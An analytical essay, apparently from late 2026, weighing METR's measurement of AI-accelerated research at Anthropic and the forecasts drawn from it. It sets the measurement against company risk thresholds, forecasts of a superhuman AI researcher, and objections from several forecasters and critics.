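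In the simplest version of Kwa's calculation, the labour uplift is the square root of the increase in code, so eight times the code gives an uplift of about 2.8x. This assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the rest. Research also needs compute for experiments, so Kwa applies Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 and gets a pace of about 1.8x. If that pace applies to software, and software is half of progress, AI capabilities improve only about 1.4 times as fast.

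There are several reasons to doubt that AI-written code is worth as much, line for line, as human code:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who were allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task.
- Researchers now write programs that they would not have bothered with before.
- Some may simply enjoy working with AI, and spend more time on code than is good for their research.

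One of Kwa's colleagues at METR suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Eight times as much code would then amount to only 2.7 times as much useful code. The labour uplift would be 1.6x, the software speedup 1.3x and the overall speedup less than 1.2x.

Kwa doubts that the discount is so large. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a general tendency to write longer programs can't explain much of the later rise. Kwa estimated a labour uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. That estimate leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis, which would make the uplift larger.

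Output has since risen much further. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reported, citing the company's securities filing, that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Under Kwa's simplest formula, 45x implies a labour uplift of 6.7x and an overall speedup of about 1.9x. This probably matches METR's result by chance, because the value of the code becomes more doubtful as its volume grows. If only a third of the new output were useful, the overall speedup would be 1.6x.

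### Two company thresholds

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress lies between 1.5x and 3x on the overall measure. In early November, the company wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment alongside the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

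The policy's threshold applies whether the doubling is observed or expected, but it remains unclear whether Anthropic accepts METR's 2x as a description of the present. AI's automation of research need only be a plausible cause of the doubling, so AI would not have to account for all of it, and Anthropic can't subtract the share that came from hiring.

METR's baseline is Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025. This also differs slightly from the policy's baseline, which is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace at some other time before AI contributed much, METR's ratio is too high for the policy's purposes. Any help from AI during METR's baseline period would make the ratio too low.

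OpenAI set a higher bar in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which defines the AI abilities it considers dangerous. A model reaches the "critical" level for self-improvement if it can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. For example, a step as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would have to take about four weeks.

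| Threshold | Overall speedup | Software speedup implied | Labour uplift implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | 2x | 3x | 9x |
| OpenAI: critical self-improvement | 5x | 9x | 81x |

The last two columns use the earlier conversion rules. OpenAI's criterion is treated there as an overall speedup because it measures the time between models without separating software from computing power.

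OpenAI describes its critical level as fully automated AI research, and the fivefold pace as a lagging sign of it. Anthropic's 2x can apply earlier, while people still lead most of the work. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

A numerical threshold matters only if the company acts on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that a company whose model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to respond to an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. On that view, the exact number matters less than how alarming the model looks to its developer.

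### Automated tasks and faster progress

In September, before METR's assessment, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded to Anthropic's chart of AI-led research. He argued that a company can delegate tasks to AI without automating them, automate tasks without automating the process they belong to, automate a process without making faster progress, and make faster progress without that progress becoming self-sustaining.

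Software engineering is Narayanan's main precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, and they release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. Narayanan expects research to go the same way, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-specify work between tasks. The highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart was still at 0%.

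Progress is also hard to judge from the inside, because researchers notice at once that they are more productive but may need years to see whether their field has advanced. Narayanan notes that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. If researchers all consult the same few models, their ideas may become more alike, which would widen this gap.

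These objections apply fully to the 26% and 12x figures, which describe how Anthropic's staff work. They apply less to METR's index, which measures what the finished models can do rather than the intermediate steps, and which rose faster. Progress on benchmarks may still not be the kind of progress Narayanan has in mind, and a loss of variety in research ideas might take more than a year to show up in the scores.

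A sceptic can also accept the acceleration but doubt that AI caused it. Davidson (2026) replies in *Updates from METR report* that the alternative explanations have consequences too. Some of the faster progress came from reinforcement learning, which made AI easier to improve. To the extent that this explains the acceleration, research effort produces more progress than forecasters had assumed, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. The reply is weaker against the researcher who credited hiring, because new staff can speed up a company even if AI is no better at research and research is no easier.

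### Which of the three numbers Anthropic has passed

Anthropic's overall speedup has probably passed 1.5x on well-specified tasks. METR's main estimate is 1.9x, and if AI caused 80% of the increase, its own contribution would still be about 1.7x. The evidence doesn't support more certainty, because the estimate with all developers' models is 1.4x and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3x. A speedup of 3x is at the top of METR's range, and METR published no estimate near 10x.

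**Software speedup.** A 1.5x speedup is a safer conclusion for software. If software supplies half of progress, METR's main estimate implies that AI has made software improve about 2.4 times as fast, and its low estimate of a 1.3x overall speedup implies about 1.5 times. A 3x software speedup is possible, but AI alone would have to double the overall pace, which is slightly more than METR's main estimate for all causes combined. A 10x software speedup would require a 5.5x overall speedup.

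Labour uplift among Anthropic's researchers has almost certainly passed 1.5x and has probably passed 3x. The square rule gives about 6x. Kwa's lower figure of 2.5x covers only coding and predates the latest jump in code output. Whether the uplift has reached 10x is unresolved. Cotra's rough estimate is 10x, but the only direct evidence for a figure that high is a poll of Anthropic's own employees.

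## What the measured acceleration implies under the models

Forecasters could use METR's finding to replace a guess about AI's current effect on research with an estimate. The AI Futures Project did this within a week, and the result overturned the forecasts it had published in August 2026. Lifland and colleagues had written then that their forecasts had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident because the evidence had improved. On November 10, they wrote that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

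### An AI-driven speedup of 1.7x

Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up overall progress by 1.7x. They base this on the doubled pace that METR measured and METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Two simple calculations give about the same answer. METR's main estimate of 1.9x is 0.9 above the old pace, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives 1.72x. Taking 80% of a doubling on a log scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74x.

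Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7x overall speedup is a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the conversion rules used earlier, it requires a software speedup of 2.4x and a labour uplift of nearly 6x. A labour uplift of 1.7x would speed up overall progress by only about 1.15x.

They also calculate that 1.7x puts Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, in which OpenBrain reaches roughly 2x overall in March 2027 and so passes 1.7x shortly before. The exact lead depends on how software speedup is converted to overall speedup. If software supplies half of all progress, OpenBrain needs only a 2.4x software speedup to reach 1.7x overall. It reaches that in January 2027, about three months after METR's measurement.

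Earlier in the year, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that real-world progress was behind the AI 2027 scenario. They mostly graded benchmarks, revenue and similar figures, so the research speedup could still be ahead of the scenario. If so, AI of a given ability helps research more than AI 2027 assumed.

The AI Futures Model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), had assumed the opposite. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets in August, it gave a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of at least 1.7x by November 2026.

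### Six ways to extrapolate

Lifland and colleagues used five simple methods and a filtered version of their simulation to forecast the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives | Models further acceleration from automation? |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | No |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | No |
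| Uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | No separate simulation of it |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Yes, by assumption |
| Simulation runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 (median) | Yes |

The **research taste** method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate, without accelerating further. The faster pace still makes the forecast date earlier, because two years of improvement at the old rate take one year at twice that rate. The method gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

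**Labour uplift.** Lifland and colleagues extrapolate Anthropic staff's self-reported speedups exponentially. This gives mid-2028, the latest of the six dates, even though it starts from the 12x that staff reported in October. Lifland and colleagues think the staff may be exaggerating, which would make the date too early, but they also see reasons to expect faster than exponential growth.

Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extends Anthropic's chart of how much of its research Claude leads. He projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. An S-shaped curve through the published figures for February and August 2026 would take Claude's share from 26% to 99% in less than ten months. But the highest level of automation on the chart, which matters most, was still at 0%, so there is no trend to extend for it.

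Each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index seems to multiply research productivity by a larger factor than the point before it. For example, one point might once have added 5% and now add 10%. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate this factor's growth linearly. If the staff's reports are accurate, their extrapolation puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, all of the uplift must have come in the past 12 months, which implies steeper growth and an arrival in July 2027.

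In Davidson's toy model, superintelligence arrives in about a year if progress can sustain itself through software alone, so the superhuman AI researcher would have to arrive before superintelligence does. This model is the least useful of the six for judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely, because it assumes one.

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share most of their evidence. The pace, the staff reports and the automation levels all describe Anthropic, and two of the methods use the AI Futures Model's account of research taste. If Anthropic is unusual, or if METR's estimate is too high, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

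### Keeping only the runs that match

For the last method, Lifland and colleagues left the simulation and its parameter ranges unchanged and kept only the runs in which AI had sped up overall progress by 1.7x in November 2026. In the median remaining run, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027.

February 2027 is several months earlier than the date from the taste extrapolation, because the simulation lets each advance in automation speed up the next one and because the surviving runs tend to start with better AI. In the median case, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. METR's interviews suggest that real AI had less, since people at Anthropic were still essential to the most important parts of model training. If real AI reached 1.7x with less research taste than AI in the surviving runs, the February date is too early.

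The forecast moves later when the runs must also match an AI-driven speedup of 1.2x in May 2026. Runs selected only for reaching 1.7x in November had typically risen faster than a run that goes from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, and they would keep rising faster afterwards. Adding the May figure changes the forecast noticeably, even though 1.2x is only an estimate.

A more general weakness of filtering is that it assumes only the model's parameters need adjusting, when a result this unlikely is also evidence that something in the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% confident in the model beforehand, and thought 1.7x had a 50% chance if the model were wrong. Since the model gave 1.7x a 4% chance, seeing that result should reduce the forecaster's confidence in the model to about 40%.

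The measurement could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised if the total acceleration were only 1.3x. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, its contribution would be about 1.24x, much closer to what the AI Futures Project had expected.

Lifland and colleagues looked for the error in both the parameters and the structure of their model, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. The first of their leading candidates is how the model treats coding just short of the automated coder milestone. In the simulation, a 2.4x software speedup from coding alone would require a coding uplift of well over 10x. If AI helps more at an earlier stage than the model assumes, a company could reach 1.7x while it still needed its engineers, and full automation would be further away than in the surviving runs.

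The team's members made their own forecasts rather than simply adopting the February date. They all think the superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually every task, will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team now wants AI companies to pause or slow frontier development together, with an international agreement to follow.

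### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She starts from the doubled overall pace and infers what AI must be doing for individual researchers.

Cotra estimates that a doubled pace reflects a software speedup of about 2.5x to 3x, but widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Under the square rule, a speedup of 2x to 3x requires a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

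That range applies to the start of the acceleration. The remaining ideas have become harder to find since then, so Cotra guesses that the uplift needed now is about 10x.

A rough calculation shows that this adjustment is plausible. Lifland's December estimate implies that each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress about 1.24 times as hard. If Anthropic's software is now one doubling ahead of the old trend, then under the square rule labour has to be 1.24², or about 1.55, times as productive to compensate. This raises the uplift behind a 2.5x software speedup from 6.25x to 9.7x.

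Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported, although both figures are rough. Cotra also doubts that the company could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

### How the speedup could compound

Cotra expects by default that researchers' uplift will keep rising as AI improves. If they can now do in a month what used to take a year, better AI should soon let them do it in less. If the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year, a conclusion she calls a naive extrapolation in her post.

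Suppose the overall pace is 2x and doubles every time AI makes what used to be a year of progress. The first such year takes six months, the second three months, and the third six weeks. However many follow, they all fit into one year. If each doubling instead takes two years' worth of progress, they all fit into two years. If the first doubling takes one year's worth of progress and each later one takes twice as much as the one before, the pace doubles every six months.

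Anthropic's record looks more like the two-year version than the one-year version, but it is a single observation and can't settle which is right. At the pace METR estimates, the company made as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as it previously made in about two years. Over roughly that period, AI's contribution grew from something small to 1.7x.

The difficulty of finding new ideas also affects both halves of Cotra's argument, because it raises the labour uplift that Anthropic must already have and the uplift needed for every later increase in pace. A 10x labour uplift today does not show whether the pace will keep doubling. That depends on whether better software adds labour faster than ideas get harder to find, which is what r measures.

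An acceleration also does not have to compound. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three measures of AI capability, which reasoning models seem to have caused. Across those measures, two separate straight lines predicted held-out data better than the alternatives, including a hyperbola, which keeps getting steeper. A new training method had raised the pace once, and the pace then held roughly steady. METR considers AI the main reason for the current acceleration, but the pace could again rise once and then hold steady if AI took over the easier half of the research and stalled on the rest.

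### Davidson's three stages

On November 12, Davidson distinguished between two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's assessment. One is that AI will soon automate all AI research. Davidson came to think this much more likely, because AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised.

He updated only moderately on the other conclusion, that progress will keep accelerating after full automation until it produces superintelligence. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI.

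The evidence is strongest for the step from capability to labour. A moderate rise in the capabilities index brought a large rise in the quality and amount of AI research labour, so Davidson now thinks this step is much stronger than he used to.

He made only a minor update on the step from labour to research effort, where a shortage of experiment compute could slow progress. If that shortage imposed a very low ceiling, as some economists have argued, extra labour could not have roughly doubled the pace. To illustrate, in the CES function from earlier, with equal weights and experiment compute on its old trend, a software speedup of 2.4x requires an elasticity of substitution above about 0.56. That excludes an elasticity of 0.5, under which software could progress at most twice as fast, but not the manufacturing estimate of 0.7.

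Davidson always found it more plausible that compute would become a limit somewhat later, and the new evidence doesn't rule that out. The evidence also has little bearing on algorithms that work only in ever larger training runs. METR's statement that it could foresee no bottlenecks is slight evidence against both concerns.

The last step, from effort to better AI, also looks a little stronger to him because of the gains from reinforcement learning.

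Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating after full automation, and is less confident than the AI Futures Project that it will. Even without further acceleration, he says, automating AI research would make progress 2x to 3x as fast, which he believes society could not handle. METR has already measured a similar speedup at Anthropic, where people still do much of the research. Either full automation will bring a speedup larger than 2x to 3x, or some of Anthropic's acceleration has causes other than automation.

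### The case that AI contributed less

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings and showed that a 7x labour uplift could explain an AI-driven speedup of about 1.6x. By November 22, he had changed his mind. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that forecasters updated too quickly and that Anthropic's experiment compute had probably grown faster than its old trend.

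METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, twice the usual experiment compute would speed up overall progress by 1.24x, even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic very likely gave its more productive researchers extra compute. In a later post, he estimates that after accounting for this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%, which he takes as a reason to favour regulation that restricts research compute.

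A share below half would reduce the AI-driven part of a doubled pace from 1.7x to less than 1.5x. It would also weaken Davidson's evidence against compute bottlenecks. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implied, labour would need to contribute only the remaining 1.2x of a 2.4x software speedup, which is possible even with a very low elasticity.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than its accounts, and if Anthropic was short of chips, it may not have been able to act on those incentives. If Anthropic bought more compute for research because AI was helping, AI is indirectly responsible for the resulting progress. The distinction between this indirect effect and AI's direct contribution still matters for a forecast, because better software does not by itself supply more chips.

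Tadepalli's other main objection is that a 7x labour uplift would have strange consequences. Adding staff brings diminishing returns, so if doubling everyone's speed helps as much as quadrupling the staff, a 7x speedup helps as much as having 49 times the staff. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. By a similar calculation, it should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing that AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both trades.

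OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, as part of *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the company's research. By Tadepalli's reading, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Both answers imply a labour uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 1.10x to 1.12x. He expects the true figure to be only slightly higher.

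These answers are a poor guide to AI's total contribution because they measure speedup relative to GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, for instance, a further 1.3x would bring the total to about 2x. METR's randomised pilot also compared a newer model with an older one and found a larger gain of 1.8x. However, its task was speeding up a program, which is the kind of work AI does well, while the survey covered a researcher's whole job. Reaching 10x would still take several gains of 1.8x.

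The wording of the question may also affect the answers. Tadepalli doubts that people who call themselves 12 times as productive would also claim to be 1,100% more productive, which means the same thing. He wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a working week, a 5x speedup, but would not apply that figure to the rest of his work.

Google's recent progress gives Tadepalli another reason for doubt. Its latest Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, even though its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than Anthropic's. If AI's help with research now decided who led the field, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. He accepts that Google may still trail on unreleased models, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

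### Real work and the step beyond research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares forecasts of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, with the horizons observed inside AI companies. According to Naam, the horizons that analysts derive from the capabilities index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, at an 80% success rate. Those in the AI 2027 scenario are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied.

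This is a serious problem for forecasts that treat benchmark horizons as a measure of real work. It affects the November update less directly, because none of its five simple methods extrapolates the time horizon. But METR's published evidence also comes from benchmarks, and Naam's comparison suggests that AI can improve quickly on benchmarks while improving more slowly on the messy work that full automation requires.

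Tadepalli makes a separate objection to the forecasts for TED-AI, which is AI that outperforms experts in every field. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as one more research problem, so faster research brings TED-AI closer. People who expect slower progress often dispute this step, because AI may need data from other fields that AI researchers can't produce. METR studied only the acceleration of AI research, so its findings give these people no reason to change their minds.

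*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) disagrees less with the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

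### Using 1.5x as an early sign

Anthropic's AI-driven speedup probably passed 1.5x around September 2026, if the estimates of 1.2x in May and 1.7x in November are right. METR was still collecting data at the time, so a careful measurement of 1.5x may arrive only after the company's speedup has risen further.

The remaining warning time depends on how the speedup grows. The speedup above 1x grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it keeps growing by the same proportion every six months, the company reaches 3x in April 2027 and 10x in November 2027. If it instead grows by the same amount each time, the company reaches 3x in early 2028 and 10x in 2035. Both curves fit the two estimates equally well.

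According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has not yet reached 1.5x. The dispute is over the cause of the acceleration rather than its size, so measuring the overall pace more precisely would not resolve it. Anthropic could help by publishing how its experiment compute has grown. Without such evidence, a new training method or a large purchase of chips could trigger a threshold at 1.5x.

A second assessment in spring 2027 would be more informative than the first. By April, the AI-driven speedup would be about 3x on the exponential path, 2.1x on the linear path, and still near 1.7x if AI had raised the pace only once. METR's methods would have some chance of detecting the gap between the exponential and linear paths.
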